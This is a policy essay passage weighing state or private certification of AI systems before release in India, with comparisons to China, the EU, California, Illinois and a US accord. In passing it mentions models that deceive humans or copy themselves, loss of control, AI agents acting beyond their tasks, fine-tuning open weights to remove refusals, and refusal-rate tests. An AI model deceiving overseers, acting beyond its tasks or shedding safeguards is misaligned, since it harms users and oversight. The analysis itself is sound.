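- eight under violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism, obscenity or false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information

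The developer writes test questions covering these risks and updates them at least once a month. It then draws random samples and checks the model's answers against fixed pass marks.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
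| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The test includes questions that a model should answer, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. These questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses all political questions would not pass either.

A developer may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, human checkers examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

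A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, which would be alarming for the hospital chatbot. Under the 90% mark, a rude remark about somebody's home region also counts as much as advice to ignore chest pain. Officials may ask for more in practice. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's article on the 2024 draft, NetEase, which sells compliance services, has advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

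### Political content and physical harm

The tests concentrate on speech. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the "core values" and discrimination groups, but only 20 on each of the other risks, which include danger to a person's physical or mental health. The refusal test has to cover only the same 17 risks.

The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks or weapon-making. A question about bombs could come under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but a developer could meet every quota without testing whether the model can write malicious software. The standard does require developers to look for hidden backdoors and monitor attempts to manipulate the model, but these requirements mostly protect the service from attackers and do little to assess what an attacker could do with it.

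The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024. Bit Wise found that this document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive humans, copy themselves, generate malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. The drafters chose to remove that passage three months later. The same article points out that the draft relied on simple questions and answers and did not require red-teaming. The final standard's output test works similarly.

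Officials' own tests could go further, but the CAC does not publish what they cover. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus mainly on content control. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can get access to models before release, but very weak evidence that such access reduces the physical and cyber harms on which the market-failure argument mainly rests.

### Approvals and waiting times

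By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 products that use approved models, according to the CAC's latest notice of approvals, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 of the filings in September and October, just over two a day.

The pace of filings has risen. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 filings by the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 a year later. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. The CAC does not publish refusals, and a company that falls short can keep trying, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applicants fail or give up.

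Little information is available on waiting times. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that the average filing time there had fallen from four months to two, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials credited one-on-one guidance for applicants. Beijing has more approved models than any other Chinese city or province, so its officials have had more practice, and other places may well be slower. The guidance is at odds with ISO's ban on certifiers advising their clients, because an office that has helped to fix a model will find it awkward to reject that model.

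Two months is a long time for a chatbot that changes every week. The Chinese standard addresses this by having developers repeat their own assessment after "important" updates, but that word is as open to interpretation as the European term "substantial".

A ministry also has to enforce its approvals. Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, reported in July 2026 that the first phase of an official campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number of services and applications on the approved lists. The products may have broken rules other than the one on filing. An Indian ministry that required certificates would need inspectors as well as examiners.

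MeitY would also find it harder than China's CAC to get access to models before release, because Indians use American chatbots in great numbers and the developers could threaten to launch elsewhere first. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the CAC mostly deals with Chinese companies that cannot easily leave. In *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*, the city's government celebrated the approval of an assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars, which runs on a Chinese model.

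### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has also put a ministry in charge of AI, but has not copied China's system. Its AI Basic Act, which Merits & Tree lists as in effect since January 2026, gives the role to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated content. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the ministry. Providers of high-impact systems, in fields such as health care and hiring, need a risk-management plan, human oversight and records of what they did. The Act encourages certification but does not make it a general condition of release. The government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines.

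Vietnam's legislature passed its AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect in March 2026 under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and notify the ministry of those they rate medium or high. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. A registered or recognised body must certify those on a list issued by the prime minister, while providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves. The law therefore makes certificates compulsory for selected systems but does not require the ministry to examine them itself, which makes it closer to supervised independent certification than to China's scheme.

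### The censorship objection

A ministry that decides which chatbots people may use can also control what those chatbots say. Critics of state approval can cite China's question banks and the March 2024 permission rule from India's MeitY as warnings.

The best reply to the concern about censorship is that a ministry can review models before release without requiring them to be censored. Officials could use the same early access to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bit Wise similarly suggests that a Chinese licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing future frontier risks. A law could limit the certifier to a short list of physical and cyber harms, require written reasons for each refusal, and let developers appeal to a court. Governments that want to censor also have other means, such as India's existing power to block online services.

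The reply works for the law as passed, but officials could later widen the list. In China the drafters dropped malware and weapons and kept subversion. In India, Vaishnaw's concern about deepfakes would give MeitY a respectable reason to add false content to a certifier's duties, which could then easily be extended to disputed claims about politicians. Even the American bill, which has no category for political opinions, covers "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, and an official could interpret either very broadly.

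The bill contains one useful safeguard. The energy secretary may propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. An Indian law could apply the same rule to the list of harms. MeitY could then update its test questions every month but would need a vote in Parliament to add a new kind of forbidden answer. The government's majority might still approve the addition, but it would have to do so in public.

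## The case for independent certifiers supervised by the state

Parliament could also limit a ministry's power by having independent certifiers issue the certificates. MeitY would write the requirements and approve the certifiers. It would then check their work, for example by retesting a few certified systems each year, and withdraw approval from any that do the job badly. India already does something similar in cybersecurity, where CERT-In approves the private firms that audit companies.

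The Pune company would pick a certifier from an approved list, pay its fee and hand over the hospital chatbot. MeitY would see the file only if it audited that certifier or if something went wrong.

Supporters expect independent certifiers to have better examiners. A private certifier can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, while a ministry usually must follow civil-service pay scales. It can also specialise, and a firm that examines only medical chatbots would soon learn their common faults. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that several private bodies would avoid the one-size-fits-all rules of a single agency, and that new fields such as robotics could have bodies of their own.

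Competition should also shorten the wait for certification. If one certifier takes four months and another takes two, developers can go to the faster one, whereas they have no alternative to a ministry with a backlog. The faster certifier may be less careful, though.

Supporters also claim that independent certifiers would be better insulated from ministers. A certifier working to a published standard would have had no reason to act when Gemini gave its embarrassing answer about Modi in 2024. A minister could still rewrite the standard or pressure a certifier whose approval was due for renewal, but it is harder to pressure five firms quietly than one ministry office.

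Private certifiers would often lack the secret information that some security tests need. This is hardly a problem for the hospital chatbot, because doctors can write the test cases and nobody needs a security clearance to read them.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, propose delegating more of the state's work to private bodies. Ordinary certifiers apply detailed requirements that someone else has written. Under this proposal, the government would set only the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would buy the services of one licensed regulator and have to follow its rules. The government would monitor the results and could revoke the regulator's licence.

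MeitY might cap the share of heart-attack patients whom a hospital chatbot wrongly tells to wait. One regulator might test its clients' chatbots every week with written cases. Another might install software that reads conversations as they happen and alerts a nurse. The Pune company would choose between them on price and convenience, and MeitY would compare how many patients each regulator's clients had misdirected.

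Under this system the ministry would not have to revise a technical standard whenever the models changed, an advantage in India, where new models have already delayed a consultation paper. India could also use expertise from abroad. Hadfield and Clark's later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), describes private regulators that would work worldwide and obtain a licence in each country. India could license a firm that had developed its methods in Europe and add its own required outcomes, such as accuracy in Marathi, though the article warns that unusual requirements may make the service more expensive.

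The scheme depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. Hospitals see enough heart attacks to count the ones a chatbot missed. But a model might help somebody make a biological weapon once in ten years, or never, so after five years without an incident nobody could tell whether a regulator was good or just lucky. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark themselves do not expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

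### Legal protection in California's SB 813

California nearly enacted a version of this system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive drafts of a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. In the early drafts, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would need a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats at an acceptable level. It would then certify AI models and applications, and decertify any that stopped meeting its requirements.

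Developers did not have to take part, so the bill offered them protection in court. The first draft made certification an affirmative defence. If a patient sued over bad advice, the Pune company could defeat the claim by showing that its chatbot was certified when the injury occurred. An amendment weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the patient could try to disprove.

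Legislators later removed the protection. By June 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Auditors called "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) would have applied the second. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later removed the commission and its standards from the bill as well.

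Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit done to the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

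The audits the law defines examine a company's internal controls, so they have the same limits as a management-system certificate and may reveal little about what a chatbot tells patients. A companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

Strong legal protection gives developers a reason to seek a certificate that no law requires. But it can leave an injured patient without compensation, and it makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers, because the certifier is in effect selling immunity. California does not offer this protection, so demand for its approved auditors depends on customers or later laws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with more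 "required or expected audits". India could create demand without legal protection by making the certificate compulsory.

### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has a more developed system, though few AI systems will go through it. Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products in seven of the eight listed categories. The eighth is biometrics, which includes face recognition. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a company may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official European standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. If the standards are still missing when the rules begin to apply, more companies will need outside assessment.

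A second group is AI built into products that already have safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. These follow the procedure in the product's own law. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explain that such products do not automatically need a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where the product's law allows this.

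If the Pune company sold its chatbot in Europe, the chatbot would probably fall into both groups. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses that makers assess themselves. But software that advises people on their symptoms is probably also a medical device, and a notified body must assess most such software. According to the Act's recitals, the procedure in the product's own law applies when the two overlap. An independent body would therefore probably examine the chatbot, mainly because of medical-device law.

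To become a notified body, an organisation applies to its country's notifying authority and lists the products it wants to assess. This authority is a ministry or its delegate, and accreditation is the preferred evidence of competence, according to CECheck's *Notified Bodies*, a guide to EU product rules. Under the AI Act, the authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. A European ministry decides who may certify, but 26 other governments can challenge its choice. India would have to create a similar outside check by law.

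The 2026 amendments make designation easier. An organisation can apply once to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law. Some bodies already designated under product laws may also assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, while they wait for designation under the Act.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI built into regulated products, which is later than the 2 December 2027 date for stand-alone systems. The 18-month permission therefore runs out about six months before the duties for built-in AI begin. It will help manufacturers who seek certificates early, but the notified bodies will still need full designation.

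The EU postponed these duties partly because standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up their national systems for conformity assessment. As a result, although Europe has decades of experience with notified bodies for other products, it has almost none with them for high-risk AI. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, received their powers under the Act on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority.

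### The Commission's powers over models

Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models, such as the one the Pune company rents. Developers can release these models in Europe without a certificate, but they have legal duties, which are heavier for the most capable models. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has chosen something close to the third option for the models themselves, with a regulator that can intervene after release.

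There is one small exception, in which the Commission would both certify a product and later police it. The AI Office also supervises many systems built on models developed by the same company or corporate group. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment before sale, the recitals make the Commission responsible for the assessment. The Commission might then be slow to find serious faults in something it had approved.

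### Auditors for the largest developers

American proposals mostly concern auditing the companies that build frontier models. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

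The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Skipping the audit can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

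Under the Illinois law, developers write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and must then follow them. The auditor therefore spends much of its time checking whether a company has kept its own promises. A company that promises little could get a clean report, and even a bad report does not stop a release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stricter system. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes. A qualified third party would test the largest ones for risks in four areas:

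- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The release of models that did not meet high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed". This is the closest of the American proposals here to a release certificate based on independent testing. Anthropic might benefit if expensive tests held back smaller rivals, but that does not make the comparison with aeroplanes wrong.

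A growing literature also covers how to audit these companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Such an assessment covers more than a model's answers, including matters such as how well a company protects its model's weights from theft. The contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and from UL Solutions, an established product-testing company. They bring practical knowledge, but some of their employers could also earn money from the audits. According to a note in the paper, authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

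### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

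| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when the company will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The White House says the auditors' task is to "monitor model safety". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, the controls are supposed to monitor the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) in critical areas and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor would presumably check whether those controls work, but the published commitments do not require any particular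 test.

The commitments leave undefined most of what would make this an audit in the usual sense. An auditor hired by the first deadline could start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what auditors may see, whether their findings will be public, or what happens after a bad report. "Monitor" could mean reading a few documents each year or having staff inside the company during training.

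The company chooses the auditor. If it also controls the auditor's work, the result is a first-party assessment under ISO's definitions, regardless of the contract's wording. The accord could still be useful, because six of the most important AI companies will have to find auditors and negotiate access, and a later law could build on what they learn.

### Why certifiers might be lenient

The main objection to independent certifiers is that they need clients. Suppose two firms may certify hospital chatbots, and one uses harder test cases. Developers can save themselves trouble by going to the other firm. The stricter firm then loses business until it makes its tests easier, even though nobody has offered or taken a bribe. Hospitals cannot tell the difference, because both firms' certificates look the same.

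The pressure could be worse in frontier auditing, where a firm may have only a handful of possible clients. An auditor can also depend on a company that pays it no fee. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator who needs such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

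Hadfield and Clark answer that each private regulator's licence should depend on results. A regulator would lose its licence if its clients' chatbots sent too many heart-attack patients home, so it could compete on price and convenience but could not profit for long from low standards. This answer is good for common, visible harms but weak for rare disasters, for the reason given above.

California lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but no payment may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but an IVO may still favor a company in the hope of being hired again. The state also softened its rule on auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the official summary of the final law, auditors may not seek or accept such a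 job while they are taking part in the audit.

Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from government money or a common fund, so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement on pollution auditors in Gujarat. MeitY could collect a standard fee from every applicant and assign the certifier by lot. The Pune company could no longer choose a lenient certifier, but it also could not choose a quicker or cheaper one, so the scheme would lose much of the competition that supporters see as one of its advantages.

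The state could instead let companies choose their certifier and make it risky for certifiers to be lenient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government periodically audit and relicense each private body. MeitY could also retest a random sample of certified chatbots on the emergency cases, using new questions, and publish how often the chatbots each certifier had passed failed the retest. The ministry would need some skilled testers for this, though far fewer than if it examined every system.

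Such checks work only if the ministry is willing to remove a certifier. California business groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405, and India may start with very few qualified firms. If MeitY had approved only two, removing one would leave half the applicants looking for a new examiner, and the ministry would face heavy pressure to give the firm another chance.

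## The case against making release depend on a certificate

Ministry and private certificates both assume that someone can learn enough by examining an AI system before release to decide whether the public may have it. Opponents of a release certificate doubt this. Many of them still want companies to test their systems, publish the results and pay for the harm they cause, but without needing permission to release them.

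### Safety depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as managers' emails do every day. The malicious part is the file, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly ordinary laboratory questions.

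Criminals could misuse any capable model, so MeitY would have to either certify models that criminals use or refuse a certificate to every capable model.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful in anyone's hands, such as sexual images of children. They treat flawed medical advice as a separate problem and think it makes sense to study the model for it. The hospital chatbot's worst fault is of this kind. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place where it is used.

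Testing a model can reveal something useful even about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, such as automating a whole cyberattack. But a ministry with that warning might reasonably delay the model's release for a few weeks while banks and hospitals repaired their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives no good reason against this.

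Supporters of certification usually reply that the state should certify systems rather than models. Engineers already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study of four ways to regulate AI, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. The reply works fairly well for the Pune company, whose chatbot does only one task.

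Testing before release works less well when the setting changes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis detection tool that did well in validation by its maker, the American hospital software company Epic, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A medical chatbot's advice to wait until morning is also riskier in a village three hours from a doctor than in central Pune. The FDA has begun to let makers get some future updates approved in advance, but not a move to a new group of patients. An Indian certifier that followed this rule would have to examine the chatbot again for use in the village.

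General-purpose chatbots have no fixed job to test, so a certifier of AI systems must either leave out the assistants that most people use or guess how people will use them. Guha and colleagues contrast chatbots with cars, whose crash tests can imitate common accidents.

### The cost to small firms

Much of the cost of certification does not depend on how many customers a product has. Suppose the fees, tests and staff time for a medical chatbot come to 5 million rupees. A start-up that serves 20 hospitals would have to recover 250,000 rupees from each, while a rival with 2,000 hospitals would need only 2,500. The start-up would pay again whenever an update required a new certificate, and it might earn nothing from the product while it waited for approval.

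Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could leave AI to a few large companies. They cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market in the United States is $1.141 billion. That figure is poor evidence of what licensing costs, because it covers research and development, much of which a careful company would do anyway. They also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services, which suggests that some of the cost of licensing does pay for safety.

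When MeitY briefly required permission in March 2024, Indian founders objected within days. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a researcher's blog post from the same week, called prior approval "massively onerous" and argued that rules should favour new entrants over established firms.

By October 2026 Indian business was more divided. Srikanth Velamakanni, chair of the technology industry association Nasscom, called voluntary measures "necessary but woefully insufficient", according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He wanted binding rules, and praised drug and aviation regulators for improving safety without stopping innovation. Those regulators approve medicines and aircraft before companies may sell them, so the comparison helps supporters of a release certificate. But he also wanted Indians to keep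 access to frontier models, which they could lose if a foreign developer decided that India's procedure was not worth the effort.

Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, asked for foreign models to face the same rules as Indian ones because they compete for the same customers. Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India, was happier with the government's existing approach. He called it "very smart" in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), when no company needed a certificate.

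A law could spare most start-ups, such as one that makes a recipe app, by exempting low-risk uses. The exemption wouldn't help the Pune company, because its product is the kind the law would be written to cover. MeitY could subsidise the company's fees or let it run a supervised trial in a few hospitals first. Guha and colleagues suggest trying out such arrangements, known as regulatory sandboxes, before introducing any licence.

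Someone also has to decide what counts as low-risk. If companies classify their own products, the maker of a symptom checker has a reason to call it a wellness app. An exemption based on computing power is easier to apply but goes out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrary. Guha and colleagues point out that small models keep matching older, larger ones. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

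### Models that anyone can download

If MeitY refused to certify an open-weight model from a foreign laboratory, a student in Pune could still download it from servers abroad. Approval would also give little assurance, because users can train a downloaded model further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The altered copy would be a different product that nobody had examined.

India could enforce a refusal only against developers within its reach. An Indian laboratory would have to wait for permission to publish its weights, while people in India could still download foreign ones. Guha and colleagues conclude that domestic restrictions on open models may do little to prevent misuse while suppressing legitimate research.

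They also think openness helps people find faults, citing OSS-Fuzz, a project that scans open-source software and has identified more than 30,000 issues. The comparison is only partly convincing. Users of ordinary software want to install the repairs its maintainers publish, but attackers will keep the old copy of a released model if researchers find that it helps with cyberattacks.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from intimate images made without consent. The first judgement is now outdated, as CERT-In's 2026 warnings about AI-assisted hacking show.

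Supporters of certification would require whoever deploys the model to get the certificate. If the Pune company built its chatbot on an altered open-weight model, it would need the same certificate as if it had rented a closed one. This works for businesses, which have an address and customers, but not for a fraudster who runs the model on a home computer and has no product to certify. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would catch some criminals who use a hosted copy, but not the fraudster at home.

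Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a release certificate can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay could still be worth having, and they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

### False reassurance

A certificate may also make people less careful. A nurse who sees a government seal on the chatbot might stop checking its advice, and patients might trust it on subjects the certifier never tested. The Pune company might stop looking for faults once it reached the pass mark. Few AI products carry a safety certificate, so there is little evidence on how strong these effects would be.

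A certificate could also help a company avoid blame. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like the idea of a safe model partly because it would simplify responsibility, since the company would be liable only if its safety guarantee failed. After a patient's death, the Pune company could tell the court that the ministry had approved its chatbot. The first draft of California's SB 813 would have made such a defence part of the law.

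Parliament could deal with the legal half of this problem by making a certificate one piece of evidence among others, as California eventually did for its audits. The other half is harder because, even if the certifier made the company display exactly what the tests covered, a patient with chest pain would be unlikely to read it.

### What would replace the certificate

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks. They consider it the most neglected defence. They also think existing institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs.

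Some defences against AI misuse have little to do with AI law. Email filters can block a malicious link whether a person or a model wrote the message. Guha and colleagues suggest investigating laboratories that make DNA to order but do not belong to the industry group that screens customers. Such defences also work against misuse of open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the burden falls largely on people who did not build the models.

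Opponents of a release certificate for AI products can instead propose a combination of voluntary tests, published reports, incident reporting, liability, sector regulators and a power to recall products.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute could begin by testing models with their developers' consent, as the United States has chosen to do. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Voluntary tests can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, but developers can decline to take part or release a model despite a bad result.

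A published safety report would let outsiders check some of the developer's work. If the Pune company listed its test cases, a doctor could notice that none were in Marathi. But the report would not reveal a failed test that the company left out. Guha and colleagues add that officials need technical expertise to verify disclosures, and that developers cannot collect some of the information that lawmakers ask for. A register of models would require less, but the state would mostly learn which models exist, and the criteria for registration might not match the risks.

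Independent audits could test whether the reports were true, but auditors would need a standard to apply, so India would have to define a good test even if it dropped the certificate. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcing it after receiving many comments and questions about what the audits had to cover.

Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting first. It needs fairly little technical capacity and can pick up risks that nobody predicted. If three hospitals reported missed heart attacks in one week, officials would know where to look. India's existing duty to report security incidents does not cover bad medical advice. In September 2026, IT ministry sources said that it did cover AI agents that acted beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the rules on the timing and content of reports (Business Standard, *No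 reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). Even under a broader duty, the death of a patient who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice would go unreported if nobody connected it with the chatbot.

Liability gives a company a reason to keep testing after it has met every written requirement. But liability fails when victims cannot prove what went wrong. Guha and colleagues describe this difficulty in American discrimination cases, where companies can use trade secrecy to keep others from examining their software. An injured patient in Pune might also face two companies, the chatbot's maker and the developer of the underlying model, each blaming the other. A new law could specify in advance which of them pays.

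A health regulator would understand a triage error better than a general AI office would. Guha and colleagues count at least eight American agencies with some authority over AI, and advise against putting a single new regulator above them. The November report in Akila News suggests that India may also leave some rules to sector regulators. But sector regulators would struggle with a general chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation. Some, like the FDA, also approve products before sale, so opponents of release certificates who rely on sector regulators accept a certificate for certain products and object only to a general one.

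A recall order would work quickly on the hospital chatbot, but not on weights that people had already downloaded. The regulator would issue it only after learning of the harm, when some patients had already received the wrong advice. If a model helped someone spread a disease, the first incident could be a catastrophe. Only the voluntary tests and the safety report are sure to come before that incident, and the developer may ignore what they reveal.

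## How a ministry would test a system, from application to certificate

A developer that needed a certificate to release a system could not ignore a bad test result. India has no procedure for such tests as of December 2026, so the process below is a design exercise. It borrows from foreign practice and from tools that India already has or is funding.

Suppose the Pune company wants to offer its chatbot to the general public as a health-advice assistant in Hindi and Tamil. People describe their symptoms in text or voice messages. The assistant answers questions, tells them how soon to see a doctor and can book a clinic appointment. The company wrote the instructions and filters, but an American developer owns the underlying model and runs it on its own servers. Suppose also that Parliament has made MeitY's testing office, STQC, the certifier.

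### The application and the technical file

The company applies with a technical file, which covers:

- what the assistant is for, and what it must not do, such as prescribe medicines
- the exact version of the model, and the company's own instructions and filters
- every tool the assistant can use, and what it can change with each
- the personal data it stores, where and for how long
- the results of all the company's tests, including the failures
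- plans for updates, and for switching the service off

STQC checks that the file is complete and then settles which version it will test. It computes a digital fingerprint of the instructions and filters, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It cannot fingerprint a model on someone else's servers, so it has to rely on the American developer's version number and a promise not to change the model under that number.

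The developer is unlikely to give its trade secrets to a start-up in Pune. American drug regulation handles a similar problem by letting the supplier of an ingredient send confidential details straight to the FDA in a "drug master file", which drug makers can cite without seeing it. STQC could likewise keep one confidential file from the developer, and every Indian company that rents the model could refer to it. If the developer refused, STQC could test only the finished assistant, and would have to decide whether that was enough.

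### Sorting by risk

CERT-In's four risk tiers are an obvious starting point, but they give a lot of weight to data, and the main danger here is bad advice. The project page for *TRACK-LLM*, a framework for testing language models, argues for judging risk by use instead. A wrong answer from a health-information assistant matters far more than one from a writing assistant, even if both run on the same model. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private Indian university, is still developing the framework with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecoms department. The IndiaAI Mission selected the project in 2024. The university warns against reading it as regulatory certification.

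STQC could sort applications into tiers by how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone, whether a professional sees the answer before anyone acts on it, how many people will use the system, and whether it can take actions itself. In the hospital, a nurse may catch the chatbot's mistakes. The public version has no nurse to check its answers, could reach millions of people and makes bookings, so it belongs in the top tier. A recipe app on the same model could go in the lowest tier, where the company would only file a declaration. STQC, rather than the company, should make the final classification.

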